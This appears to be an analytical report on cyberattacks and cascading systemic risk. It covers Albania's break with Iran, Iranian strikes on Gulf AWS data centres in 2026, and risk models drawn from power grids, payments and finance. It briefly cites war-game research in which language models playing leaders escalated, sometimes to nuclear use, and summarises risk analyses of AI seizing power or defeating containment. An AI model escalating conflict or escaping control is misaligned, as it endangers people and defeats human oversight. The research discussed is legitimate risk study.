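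On September 7, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama cut diplomatic ties with Iran and gave its embassy staff 24 hours to leave. The United States Institute of Peace dates the decision a day earlier and says no country had previously cut ties over a cyberattack. Rama called the response "extreme" but "fully proportionate", according to DW's *Albania cuts ties with Iran amid cyberattack allegations* (2022). Yet Al-Monitor (2022) quotes him as saying that the damage was minimal, every system was working again and the hackers hadn't permanently wiped any data.

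Breaking relations with Iran did Albania little harm and had a practical benefit. Albania had been expelling Iranian diplomats since 2018 over alleged covert activity, and Zaimi judges that closing the embassy deprived Iranian intelligence of much of its local presence. But the hacking continued. Three days after the break, the same group attacked a police database, and in November it published the names and contact details of 600 Albanian intelligence officers.

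CPO Magazine's *Albania Drops Diplomatic Ties With Iran in First-Ever Severance of Relations* reports that Albania also asked its NATO partners for assistance. Under Article 5 of the NATO treaty, members regard an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all. NATO has invoked Article 5 once, after the attacks of September 11, 2001. NATO leaders agreed in 2014 that a cyberattack could qualify and that they would decide case by case. They have never published a threshold, and invoking the article requires every member's agreement.

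Rama's government considered invoking Article 5 but decided against it, so the allies never had to decide whether it applied. The facts suggest why. Nobody had died and the systems were running again, so the incident was hard to describe as an armed attack. If some allies had rejected a request, Iran would have learned that the clause didn't cover attacks like this one, and not asking kept it uncertain. Invoking the clause would not have guaranteed a military response either, because it obliges each ally only to take the action it "deems necessary". Albania already had American investigators working on the case and a NATO statement that mentioned "possible collective responses".

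Late that July, Iran's Fars news agency had said Iran could attack the MEK in Albania with missiles and drones. Such an attack would have been much harder to keep below the threshold. Albania waited almost eight weeks before responding to the hack. By then it had the results of several investigations, and it chose a response that didn't damage anything in Iran. The hacked networks served Albanians, so no other country lost a service it relied on.

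Albania's weak network security let the hackers in, but they had a reason to attack because Albania had accepted a risk on behalf of a much stronger ally. Pauwels describes weak states as a liability for their region, but in this case a powerful state's policy exposed a weak one to attack.

### The Gulf in 2026

The war on Iran spread to countries that had not started it. The United States and Israel began bombing on February 28, 2026, and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated against Israel, American bases and Gulf states allied with the United States. It also attacked merchant ships and laid mines in the Strait of Hormuz, according to IBTimes Australia's *Strait of Hormuz Latest* (2026). About a fifth of the world's oil normally passes through the strait, a narrow channel between Iran and Oman.

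On March 1 Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and a strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* describes this as the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region. Iran also hit heavy industry, and The National's *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network* (2026) lists longer-term damage at Emirates Global Aluminium and QatarEnergy.

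AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, separate groups of data centres meant to fail independently. Suppose a region has three zones, each with a 1% chance of being lost in a given year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing two or more is about 0.03%. If a war gives each zone a 50% chance of being lost, the chance of losing two or more is 50%. The drones knocked out two of the three UAE zones at once, and in April a second Bahraini zone went down and took the whole region offline.

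In September AWS said it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). Most customers had already moved, helped by warnings and backups. AWS had recommended moving after the first Bahraini zone was damaged in March, weeks before the second one failed, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Copies in another country protected customers when copies in a neighbouring zone could not.

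EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) found that work on more than $100 billion of major AI infrastructure projects in the Gulf had generally continued despite the strikes, though insurance costs had risen sharply and some developers' boards had become more cautious. Microsoft announced more than $10 billion of investment in Gulf technology by 2030, but only $2 billion of that was new. Companies may be finishing projects they have already started without yet having decided whether to build more.

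The UAE is reconsidering the design of its planned five-gigawatt AI campus. Reuters' sources expect a network of sites across the country instead of one campus in Abu Dhabi, with some facilities underground (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). If ten sites shared the load equally, a strike that disabled one would remove a tenth of the capacity, but the UAE would have ten places to defend. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is going ahead near an air base that hosts American troops. Iran's armed forces released a video in April that threatened the site, and in October the speaker of Iran's parliament threatened anyone who gave money, land or energy to AI companies that aid attacks on Iran.

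### What the closed strait cost outsiders

Estimates of traffic through the strait vary widely because few ships now cross with their tracking signals on. In November the IMF's tracker recorded two crossings in a day, compared with about 85 before the war, while a British monitoring agency put total traffic at 35% of normal. The difference is mostly ships that switch off their signals, often under American escort. IBTimes Australia reports one estimate of about 28 such ships a day and a separate count of about six visible ones. Together they make up roughly 40% of pre-war traffic, close to the British figure.

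An interim agreement in June briefly raised traffic, but fighting resumed in July. By early December the world was still losing about five million barrels of oil a day, according to The Straits Times' *Oil rises for third day on report of intensified Hormuz clashes* (2026). The American blockade of Iran's ports caused two million barrels of that daily loss by stopping Iranian exports. Brent crude was trading near $95 a barrel.

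The cost fell heavily on countries with no part in the war. In April the IMF estimated that the war would hurt emerging and developing economies almost twice as much as advanced ones (Al-Monitor, 2026). It expected more expensive fuel and fertiliser to push up food prices, mainly in poor countries that import their energy. In the severe scenario in the IMF's *War Darkens Global Economic Outlook and Reshapes Policy Priorities* (2026), the disruption lasts into 2027, global growth is 2% in both 2026 and 2027, and inflation rises above 6%. By July the growth forecast for 2026 was 3%, down from 3.5% growth in 2025 but above the severe scenario.

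Poor importing countries suffered because they relied on a strait they couldn't replace, and better security within those countries would not have lowered their fuel bills. The strait is a hub because of geography. The UAE and Bahrain are neither poor nor weakly governed, and their exposure came mainly from their location and whom they host.

### What AI contributed to the Gulf crisis

AI had little to do with the strait's closure. Iran could close it because Iran lies along its northern shore, and did so with mines, missiles, drones and threats that frightened insurers.

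The strikes on the data centres had a closer link to AI. The Gulf had attracted these centres with cheap energy and plentiful money, and Fars said Iran had struck the Bahraini site to learn what part such centres played in supporting its enemies' military and intelligence work. Kahn notes that several news organisations had reported American forces using Claude for intelligence assessments and target identification, and that Claude runs on AWS. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames Washington for giving commercial buildings a military use. The documented harm was to ordinary cloud services such as payments, and no outside source has established whether the strikes also interrupted military computing. Iran also attacked an aluminium company and a gas company, so it might have hit Amazon's buildings for their economic value alone.

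Heavy investment in AI and other technologies partly offset the economic damage from the energy shock, according to PBS's *World economy expected to grow sluggish 3% this year, IMF says* (2026).

Law and management professors S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang see the strait's closure as a warning about AI. They argue in The Wire China that Iran hurt the United States by damaging things the whole world relies on, and that an attacker with a powerful hacking model could do the same by finding a single flaw. They imagine a cyberattack that paralyses China's energy system and causes shortages everywhere, as the COVID-19 lockdowns did. The comparison works for how far the damage spreads, but less well for how long it lasts. Iran can threaten ships for as long as it has drones, whereas a software flaw becomes less useful to attackers as people install the fix. To cause months of shortages, a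 hacker would have to destroy equipment or keep finding new ways in.

### Less time, uncertain blame and forged evidence

Military AI could also make governments more likely to fight. Garcia (2026), writing for the Global Challenges Foundation, argues that systems that analyse intelligence and recommend actions leave commanders less time for judgement and push rivals to match their speed. In a crisis between nuclear powers, leaders might approve a strike before they understood what was happening. Garcia is reasoning about how people are likely to behave under pressure and doesn't measure how often this happens.

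A fast attack forces a quick decision only if waiting makes the victim worse off. Albania could take eight weeks to respond to the attack on its websites because waiting put them at no greater risk. A general whose radar screens go blank may fear that missiles are already on the way and have only minutes to decide. Hacking is therefore most dangerous when it affects warning and command systems, where the victim has little time and can't tell spying or theft from preparation for an attack.

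Some evidence comes from games. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of eight imaginary countries. Every model escalated to some degree, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. But the models are now several generations old, no government has handed such decisions to a chatbot, and the simulated wars had no real consequences for the models. Human players have been more cautious. Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist who examined crisis games at the US Naval War College, reported in 2017 that players were reluctant to answer cyberattacks with force.

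Even before AI, it could be hard to identify who was behind a cyberattack. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained planted clues that led some researchers to suspect North Korea. American prosecutors later attributed it to officers of Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU. AI could make such deception easier, because investigators rely partly on coding and language habits that a model can copy or remove.

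AI that helps attackers imitate one another can greatly reduce how confident a government should be about who attacked it. Suppose investigators first think an attack is equally likely to have come from a hostile neighbour or from somebody else, and then find traces typical of the neighbour's hackers. If the neighbour leaves such traces in 80% of its attacks and other attackers do in 10% of theirs, the chance that the neighbour is responsible is 89%. If AI helps others imitate the neighbour so well that half of their attacks carry the same traces, the chance falls to 62%. A government that still treated the traces as proof would be wrong in 38% of such cases instead of 11%.

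Attackers' use of AI can also leave evidence. Anthropic traced the 2025 espionage campaign through activity on its own service. An attacker who runs an openly available model on private machines leaves no such record.

Forged evidence has so far done less damage to peace than many people feared. In March 2022 a fabricated video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to surrender. It was crude, he rebutted it the same day, and the army fought on. A more alarming case involved no AI. In December 2016 a website published an invented Israeli threat to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons, and Pakistan's defence minister responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry said the story was false, and the matter ended there. Better forgeries would probably fool more people, but officials can still ask the other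 government whether a statement is real. The danger is greater during fighting, when governments may have stopped speaking to each other or may not believe the answer.

### The record of restraint

Governments have so far usually answered cyberattacks with measures well short of force. The United States and its allies publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya and responded with sanctions and criminal charges. Albania ordered Iran's embassy to close after a cyberattack in 2022. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging fire.

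Political scientists who expect this restraint to last argue that most damage from cyberattacks is reversible, and that tempers can cool while investigators look for the culprit. They add that attackers often choose hacking because they want to hurt an opponent without starting a war. Public opinion may also encourage restraint. *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (Kreps and Schneider, 2019) found in survey experiments that Americans were less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack than against a physical attack with the same effects.

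A record of few or no military responses to cyberattacks doesn't prove that the risk of one is small. If 50 serious cyberattacks had passed without a military response, the chance that any one attack provokes a response could still be as high as about 6%. At that rate, 50 attacks in a row would pass without a response about one time in 20. Past attacks also killed few people, so they are weak evidence of how governments would respond to a hack that crashed aircraft or poisoned a city's water.

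AI might also raise the danger by making attacks more frequent. Suppose each serious attack has a 1% chance of provoking a military response, independently of the others. With ten attacks a year, the chance of at least one response is about 10%, and with a hundred it is 63%. The risk of fighting could therefore rise even if governments were as patient with each attack as they are now.

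## How risk researchers model these chains

The main feature of a cascade is that one failure makes others more likely. Treating attacks as independent simplifies the arithmetic but leaves this out. Researchers model these chains with equations or diagrams, and only a few of their methods have been tested against real events.

### How many failures each failure causes

The simplest method is a branching model. It needs one number, R, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. Epidemiologists use the same letter for the number of people one patient infects. A single initial failure leads on average to R failures in the next round, R² in the round after that, and so on. If R is below 1 the rounds shrink, and the expected size of the whole cascade, counting the initial failure, is

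1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

If each failure causes an average of R further failures, the average cascade has 2 failures in total at R = 0.5 and 10 at R = 0.9. When R is above 1, each round of failures tends to be larger than the last, and some cascades continue until nothing is left to fail.

When R is close to 1, small changes in it have a large effect on the average size of a cascade. If each company in a large group can log in to 20 others, and an intruder in one company has a 4.5% chance of getting into each of the 20, R is 0.9. If better hacking tools raise that chance to 4.75%, R rises to 0.95 and the average cascade doubles from 10 companies to 20. No single company would notice a change of a quarter of a percentage point. Cascades also vary widely in size, since about 40% of these break-ins go no further than the first company and a few very large ones account for most of the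 damage.

With R = 0.9, ten initial break-ins lead to about 100 breached companies. Stopping eight of the ten would cut the total to 20, and so would lowering R alone to 0.5. Strengthening badly protected companies reduces both initial break-ins and R, because it makes those companies harder to enter from outside and from a neighbour. Reducing everyone's dependence on a hub lowers only R.

Power companies keep good enough records to test the idea. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2015), in *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network*, took 14 years of data from a North American utility and sorted 10,942 automatic line outages into cascades. They assigned an outage to the same cascade if it came within an hour of the previous one, and started a new round after any gap of more than a minute. They found 6,687 cascades, of which 84% ended in the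 first round. The average cascade had 1.64 outages, which puts R at 0.39 at most. R is probably lower, because some cascades began with several outages at once.

The same counts show how a single R can mislead. Only 16% of first rounds led to a second, but 55% of later rounds led to another. If both rates hold steady, cascades of six or more rounds are about 11 times as common as the overall rate of 27% would suggest. One likely reason is that the surviving lines have to carry more power, so each loss makes the next more likely. But a storm can also knock out several lines in a row without one outage causing another, and the one-hour rule would count that as a cascade. In 23% of the steps from one round to the next, the same line failed again.

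### When two networks depend on each other

A power grid needs computers to control it, and the computers need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models what can happen when two networks rely on each other. In the model, each power station is paired with one computer, and the two depend on each other. A station or computer works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network.

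The failures then pass back and forth between the stations and the computers. Some stations fail, and their partner computers fail with them. This leaves other stations cut off from the main grid, so they stop too and take their own computers down. Losing those computers isolates still more computers, whose stations fail in turn.

The equations give the share of each network still working after each step. If each station and computer has four connections on average within its own network, and 45% of the stations fail at the start, the share still working falls from 55% to 46%, then to 35%, 28%, 21%, 11% and finally zero.

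The collapse is abrupt. If 38% of the stations fail at the start, about 37% of each network ends up still working. If 39% fail, nothing survives. A single network that didn't depend on another would still have 54% of its stations working after losing 39%, and would not break up completely until 75% had failed. A single random network whose members have k connections on average holds together if more than 1/k of them survive the initial failure, while for an interdependent pair the threshold is about 2.46/k.

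An operator who had seen such a system come through several smaller losses would therefore have little warning of the one that destroyed it.

Buldyrev and colleagues also found in their model that having a few very well-connected hubs makes a pair of interdependent networks more fragile. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected member of the other, and it fails when that member does. In a single network, hubs limit the harm from random failures, because most failures hit minor members and the hubs hold the rest together. The poorly connected member resembles the small contractor whose login opens a large cloud company's systems, and the finding is one of the better theoretical arguments for worrying about weak members.

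But the model rests on drastic assumptions. It pairs each station at random with exactly one partner, and nothing has a backup. A station cut off from the main grid shuts down completely, although in practice a town with its own generator may keep its lights on. The team tested the equations only on simulated networks. Its 2010 paper in *Nature* used Italy's blackout of September 2003 as an illustration, not as a test of the model's predictions.

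Power engineers have a more basic objection. When a station fails, many network models hand its load to its nearest neighbours, but real current redistributes itself over the whole grid according to physical laws, so a distant line may take the strain while a neighbour carries nothing. In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) modelled the loss of one station at a time in 40 areas of the eastern American grid. They measured the damage both by how many generators each point could still reach on a map of connections and with a simulation that calculated power flows.

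The two measures followed similar trends on average, but their correlation across individual simulations was only 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Many failures that hardly changed the map led to very large blackouts.

The difference matters when people use such models to decide what to guard. In 2009, two Chinese researchers used a map-based model to argue that attacks on the least busy American stations could do disproportionate damage, and their paper alarmed officials in Washington. In the power-flow simulation, disabling the ten busiest stations in an area cut off 72% of demand on average, compared with 20% for ten random stations and 5% for ten of the least busy. Hines and colleagues concluded that defending the busy, well-connected stations was probably good value. For electricity, at least, this supports the view that the main danger is at the centre of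 the network.

Their benchmark was another simulation, but data from real outages support the same conclusion. Dobson and colleagues found that the next line to fail was a direct neighbour only 17% of the time. In 60% of cases it was further away, and half of all steps covered more than 100 miles. If other systems behaved similarly, a government that looked for its vulnerable links only among its immediate neighbours could miss most of them.

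### Links that absorb small losses and spread large ones

Connections between banks can also protect them, because a loss does less harm when many creditors share it. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, studied when these connections become dangerous instead. In their model, banks borrow from one another to invest, and each must cover deposits, wages and taxes before repaying other banks. A bank whose investments do badly sells its long-term projects early, at a loss. If that doesn't raise enough, it defaults, and the banks it owes may default too.

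In a simplified example, ten banks can each absorb a loss of 10. One collapses and fails to repay the others a total of either 45 or 180.

| How the banks lend | Other banks that fail after a loss of 45 | Other banks that fail after a loss of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| In a ring, each to one other | 4 | 9 |
| Everyone to everyone | 0 | 9 |
| Everyone to everyone within two separate groups of five | 4 | 4 |

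When all the banks lend to one another, a loss of 45 costs each of the nine others 5. Each can absorb 10, so they all survive. A loss of 180 costs them 20 each, and all nine fail, as they would after any loss above 90. If the banks are split into two groups that don't lend to each other, the small loss does more damage, but the large one leaves half the system untouched. Any loss the failed banks can't absorb falls on their depositors and other outside creditors.

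Acemoglu and colleagues proved a general version of this. A fully connected network is safest against small shocks and a ring is the most fragile, but against large shocks loosely connected groups are safest. Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England had suspected this in 2009, when he called such networks "robust-yet-fragile".

One weak bank in a dense network is therefore mostly harmless if its losses are small. But the threshold depends on the total loss, so many small failures in the same week can have the same effect as one large failure. A flaw in software that many minor banks share could push a system past that threshold, even if none of the banks matters individually.

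The results apply less directly to hubs, because the basic model gives every bank the same total lending and borrowing. To find the bank whose failure would do the most harm after a large shock, Acemoglu and colleagues defined a "harmonic distance", which captures how exposed each bank is to distress at another. The bank closest to all the others by this measure may be too interconnected to fail, and the usual measures of how central a bank is can miss it. In their work on ordinary supply chains, where losses pass on roughly in proportion, they found that the risk of a deep downturn rises when connections are uneven, with a few suppliers serving nearly everyone, and that the number of connections hardly matters.

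### A simulated attack on payments and a real one

In *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (2020), New York Fed economists Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee compared attacks on hubs with attacks on small members, using payment records from Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments. They assumed that an attacked bank could receive money for a day but not send any, so funds would pile up there while other banks ran short. They counted a bank as impaired if its end-of-day reserves fell far enough below their usual level.

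| Who stops sending payments | Simulated effect |
|---|---|
| One of the five most active banks | Impairs 38% of the other banks, measured by assets |
| A technology supplier with several large and medium-sized clients | Impairs 60% of banks, measured by assets |
| The worst possible group of American banks with under $10 billion each | Impairs at least one of the largest banks on 9% of days |
| The same, with banks of up to $50 billion | On 40% of days |
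| The under-$10 billion group plus small branches of foreign banks | On 72% of days |

Eisenbach and colleagues lowered the 38% to 31% in the version published in 2022. In their analysis, hubs are by far the greater danger because a single failure is enough. Small banks matter only in groups. The 9% is the share of days when some damaging group existed, and an attacker would have had to find that group and disable all its members at once. The 72% is also weak evidence about poorly protected institutions, because many of the foreign branches belong to very large banks abroad.

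The worst results would occur if banks that felt threatened held on to their cash. The payments they didn't make could exceed 2.5 times America's daily economic output. The shortfall would grow from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion by the fifth.

A real attack allowed a partial check. *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2023) used confidential records of a multiday attack on a company that provided core services to many American banks. The company took its systems offline to limit the damage, so its customers could no longer send Fedwire payments in the normal way.

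On the first day, those customers sent 33% fewer payments than other banks, worth 46% less in total. They would have sent none if they hadn't switched to slower manual methods. The attack disrupted 0.32% of all Fedwire payments that day, and would have disrupted 0.7% without the manual methods.

The disruption also spread to banks that had never used the company. For each 1% of exposure a bank had to the company's customers, its incoming payments from them fell by 0.7%. Smaller banks borrowed from the Federal Reserve, larger ones borrowed from each other, and the very largest drew on their own reserves. The Federal Reserve kept Fedwire open into the evening, and banks used the extra hours to catch up, which mostly prevented a third round of disruption.

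Kotidis and Schreft note that the results of earlier simulations depended on assumptions about how banks would react, and that those simulations left out backup plans. The real attack they studied did much less damage than the simulated failure of a large supplier. Backup plans explain part of the difference, and the rest probably comes from which banks the supplier served. Ten banks send 60% of Fedwire payments, and the biggest banks usually connect to Fedwire directly rather than through a supplier. The failure of a supplier that served those ten might still do the damage Eisenbach and colleagues calculated.

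### Losses passed between industries

Economists have long kept input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. In the early 2000s the engineer Yacov Haimes and his colleagues adapted these tables to estimate inoperability, the share of its normal output that an industry loses in a disaster. The equation is

q = (I − A)⁻¹c

Here c lists each industry's initial loss, A lists how much each industry depends on each of the others, I is the identity matrix (the matrix equivalent of the number 1), and q lists the final losses.

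Suppose an attack costs the electricity industry 10% of its output. Telecoms loses half a percent for every percent that electricity loses, and electricity loses 0.4% for every percent that telecoms loses. The equation then becomes

q₁ = 0.4q₂ + 0.10
q₂ = 0.5q₁

and the solution is a loss of 12.5% for electricity and 6.25% for telecoms. The losses build up in rounds, as in the branching model. Electricity's 10% costs telecoms 5%, which costs electricity another 2%, which costs telecoms another 1%. Each trip around the loop is a fifth the size of the last, so electricity's total is 10% × 1/(1 − 0.2).

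Poor protection tends to raise an industry's entry in c. A hub is an industry that many others depend on heavily in A, so even rare initial losses there can do great damage.

The method is simple to use but easily misapplied. If an attack knocks out both industries entirely, the same equation gives losses of 175% and 187.5%, because it adds knock-on losses to industries that have already lost everything. It also holds every dependence fixed, so customers can't switch suppliers and rivals can't gain business. Customers of NotPetya's victims who had five or more suppliers showed no measurable loss. The equation can't reproduce that result unless someone lowers those customers' entries in A. Because the original tables trace how a fall in demand passes back to suppliers, they are poorly suited to modelling sudden shortages. Critics have concluded that governments shouldn't use the method to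 decide which industries to protect first.

*In and out of lockdown* (2021) describes a more elaborate, dynamic model that treats each industry separately, allows for shocks to both supply and demand, and follows the economy as it adjusts. The model forecast that British output in the second quarter of 2020 would be 21.5% below that of the last quarter of 2019, close to the official estimate of 22.1%. This is the best match to a real event among the methods here, but it is a match on a single total, and errors in different industries can cancel out. The modellers also knew where the shock would strike because governments had announced which businesses would close, whereas a cyberattack would come without that notice.

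### Maps without numbers

For many of the worst crises, nobody has a usable R or a table of dependences. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) instead breaks such scenarios down by which critical system a threat would disable, how the failure would spread around the world, and how people would fail to prevent or limit it. A system is critical if disturbing it beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Failures may spread through air and water, through things that copy themselves, such as germs and computer worms, or through transport and communication networks.

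Their eight scenarios range from an asteroid impact to weaponised AI. Comparing them shows where one precaution would protect against several dangers. An asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption and a nuclear war could all block sunlight and ruin harvests, so ways of producing food without much sun would help with all three.

Weak institutions are relevant to how prevention fails. Avin and colleagues contrast a pandemic that begins because a country underinvests in monitoring animal disease with one that escapes from a laboratory. The germ and its route around the world could be the same in both cases, but the remedies would be completely different. They didn't complete the part of their table on failed prevention because it would split every scenario into many finer ones.

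*Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) describes a global crisis as the product of slow stresses and a fast trigger. It identifies three ways in which crises become entangled: several systems may suffer from the same stress, trouble in one may cause another to fail, or two may keep making each other worse. The 2026 war on Iran fits this scheme fairly well. The trigger was the bombing, the stress was the world's reliance on one narrow strait, and the disruption spread from oil to fertiliser and food prices.

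An arrow with a plus sign on such a map means that more of one thing leads to more of another. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of governments that restrict trade when food becomes expensive, which usually drives prices higher still. The map shows that a loop exists, but not whether its effects fade or keep growing. Electricity and telecoms in the example above also form a loop with two plus signs, and it adds only a quarter to the original loss. If both dependences were 1.1, the losses would grow until the systems collapsed, but the map would look the same.

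Arnscheidt and colleagues also separate hazards, such as a new germ, from vulnerability, which determines how bad the result is, and from amplification, which makes the result larger than the original blow. They think the world has become more vulnerable as it has become more connected, less diverse and more reliant on technology. To explain the effect of connection, they borrow a thought experiment about 100 ladders leaning against a wall. If the ladders are tied together, each is much less likely to fall, but if any fall, they all do. Acemoglu and colleagues derived the same result mathematically for finance.

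Insurers need loss estimates to set prices and hold reserves. In 2023 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, published a scenario in which hackers disrupt a major payments system, and estimated that the world economy would lose $3.5 trillion over five years. That was a weighted average of three versions, with losses ranging from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. That average implies a weight of no more than about 9% for the worst version. Moving another ten percentage points of weight from the mildest version to the worst would add $1.4 trillion to the estimate. Such estimates help insurers judge whether they could pay their claims, but they depend heavily on the choice of weights, which no data can settle.

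Most of these scenarios start with one dramatic event. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes such "decisive" AI risks from "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms, such as fraud, manipulation and lost trust, weaken a society until it collapses from a shock it would once have survived. The branching formula shows why this slow damage could be easy to overlook. If erosion raises R by 0.05 a year, starting at 0.5, the average cascade grows from 2 failures to 2.2 in the first year and from 10 to 20 in the ninth, though R rises by the same amount in both years. The formula assumes this steady erosion, and whether AI is causing it in any real society is an open question.

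### AI risk pathways and where the probabilities come from

In several recent papers, researchers try to replace general warnings about AI with step-by-step accounts of how harm could occur. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) contains flowcharts for six dangers, including cyberattacks, loss of control and geopolitical conflict. Each flowchart runs from a hazard through an event to a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with dangerous knowledge, the event is the release of a germ, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin also describes each danger on seven dimensions, such as whether the harm is intended and whether it develops linearly or reinforces itself.

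The flowcharts help people see where a safeguard could break the chain, but they are weaker on what happens after the event. Chin classes biological and similar weapons as a linear risk, whose effects fall mainly on those directly involved. That can't be right for a contagious germ, because its spread depends on R, the average number of people each case infects, and most of its victims would have had nothing to do with its release. Chin says the method maps pathways and doesn't try to measure them.

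In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) set out the barriers that would have to fail before AI could destroy humanity or permanently disempower it, including technical alignment, testing, containment, government, intervention and recovery. They insist that evidence for one step doesn't support the whole chain. For example, showing that AI can find software flaws is little evidence that a cyberattack could end civilisation. They decline to estimate a probability.

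Their caution is reasonable, because multiplying guesses can produce almost any answer. Suppose each of the six barriers fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, all six fail together in one crisis in a million. Now suppose that one crisis in a hundred has a cause that disables all six, such as a war in which governments abandon their own safety rules. The chance of total failure becomes about one in a hundred, or 10,000 times higher, even though each barrier's failure rate rises only from 10% to about 11%. Common-mode failures like this matter as much for safeguards as for banks and computers.

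Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) breaks the argument that AI systems could seize power from humanity into six steps, gives each a probability between 40% and 95%, and multiplies them to reach about 5% by 2070. Raising the two least likely steps from 40% to 60% would give about 12%. By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Numbers like these make a person's reasoning easier to check and dispute, but they remain one person's judgement about events that have never happened.

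### Why rare cascades are hard to check

Large cascades are too rare for modellers to check their predictions against what happens, as they can with forecasts of tomorrow's electricity demand. Dobson and colleagues note that engineers have built many simulations of spreading blackouts, each of which includes only some of the dozens of ways one outage can lead to another. Modellers can identify a bad simulation by comparing it with records of thousands of small outages. The August 1996 blackout was among the most serious in western North America, but no one can work out from a single case how such events usually unfold.

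Suppose one model implies a disaster every 100 years and another a disaster every 1,000 years, and that at first both seem equally plausible. The chance of 30 years without a disaster is 74% under the first model and 97% under the second, so after 30 such years the first model would still have a 43% chance of being right. The system would also have changed in that time. Records of cyberattacks from before 2025, for example, describe a period when neither criminals nor victims had today's AI models.

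Near-misses offer more data, because chains stop early much more often than they continue. Suppose that out of 1,000 intrusions, 100 spread to other organisations, 5 disrupted a whole country and none led to fighting between states. The record gives good estimates of the first two steps, 10% and 5%, but very little information about the last, because five national disruptions without a war are compatible with any chance of war per disruption up to about 45%. The step that matters most has the fewest observations, and the line outages suggest it may not resemble the earlier ones, since a cascade that had already spread once was more than three times as likely to spread again.

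A near-miss can also show which barrier held, and so how much reassurance to take from it. The banks in Kotidis and Schreft's study coped because they had manual alternatives and a central bank willing to extend its hours, and both would probably be there next time. In the published version, Kotidis and Schreft add that large banks coped better than small ones. The theft from Bangladesh Bank stopped short of $951 million largely by chance, because of a misspelt word and a street that shared its name with a tanker under sanctions, so it is not evidence that the financial system is resilient.

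Researchers can't tell from a near-miss how close the disaster was, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the barrier had failed. The people involved also learn from near-misses, and attackers may too, so the next attempt will meet different defences. Most near-misses stay private. Kotidis and Schreft could trace the one they studied only because the Federal Reserve records every Fedwire payment, and even then they had to withhold the supplier's name, the dates and the nature of the attack.

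## What stops a local breach from becoming a wider crisis

In the attack that Kotidis and Schreft studied, bank staff more than halved the disruption to Fedwire by switching to slower manual methods of sending payments. This fallback protected many other banks even though the attack had already succeeded.

Organisations can also put barriers inside their networks, governments can set minimum standards and help those who can't meet them, and customers can spread their dependence over more providers. These measures all take money or effort, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

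### Barriers inside a network

The blast radius of a breach is the greatest damage it can do before someone contains it. Suppose a company has 1,000 computers and no internal barriers, so an intruder in one can reach them all. If the company divides them into 20 groups of 50, and an intruder in one group has a 5% chance of getting into each of the others, a breach reaches about 98 computers on average.

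Dividing a network into separate groups does little to contain a breach if the same password works in all of them. NotPetya spread across Maersk's network using one administrator's password. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026), written by Estonian officials, bankers and technology specialists, therefore recommends issuing credentials for a single task and cancelling them when it ends. It also recommends that regulators cap the number of internet-facing entry points and privileged accounts that each important organisation may keep, and lower the cap every year.

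The last resort is to disconnect the affected system, which hurts the people who rely on it. In late November 2026 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions detected a cyberattack, and officials took the portals for state pensions and a disability benefit offline as a precaution, according to LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists*. The shutdown may have stopped something worse. But an attacker who wants to disrupt a country partly succeeds by frightening officials into switching services off.

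Raieste and colleagues want AI to contain minor incidents without waiting for a person, under rules that the law sets in advance and courts can review afterwards. Speed matters because intruders can now pass access to a second group in seconds. But false alarms make automatic containment risky. Suppose a hospital's monitoring system examines 100,000 events a day, one of which is an attack, and wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000. It would raise about 100 false alarms for each real one. If every alarm cut off a machine, the system would do more damage than most attackers. That is a good reason to limit automatic action to steps that staff can quickly undo.

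### Estonia's minimum viable state

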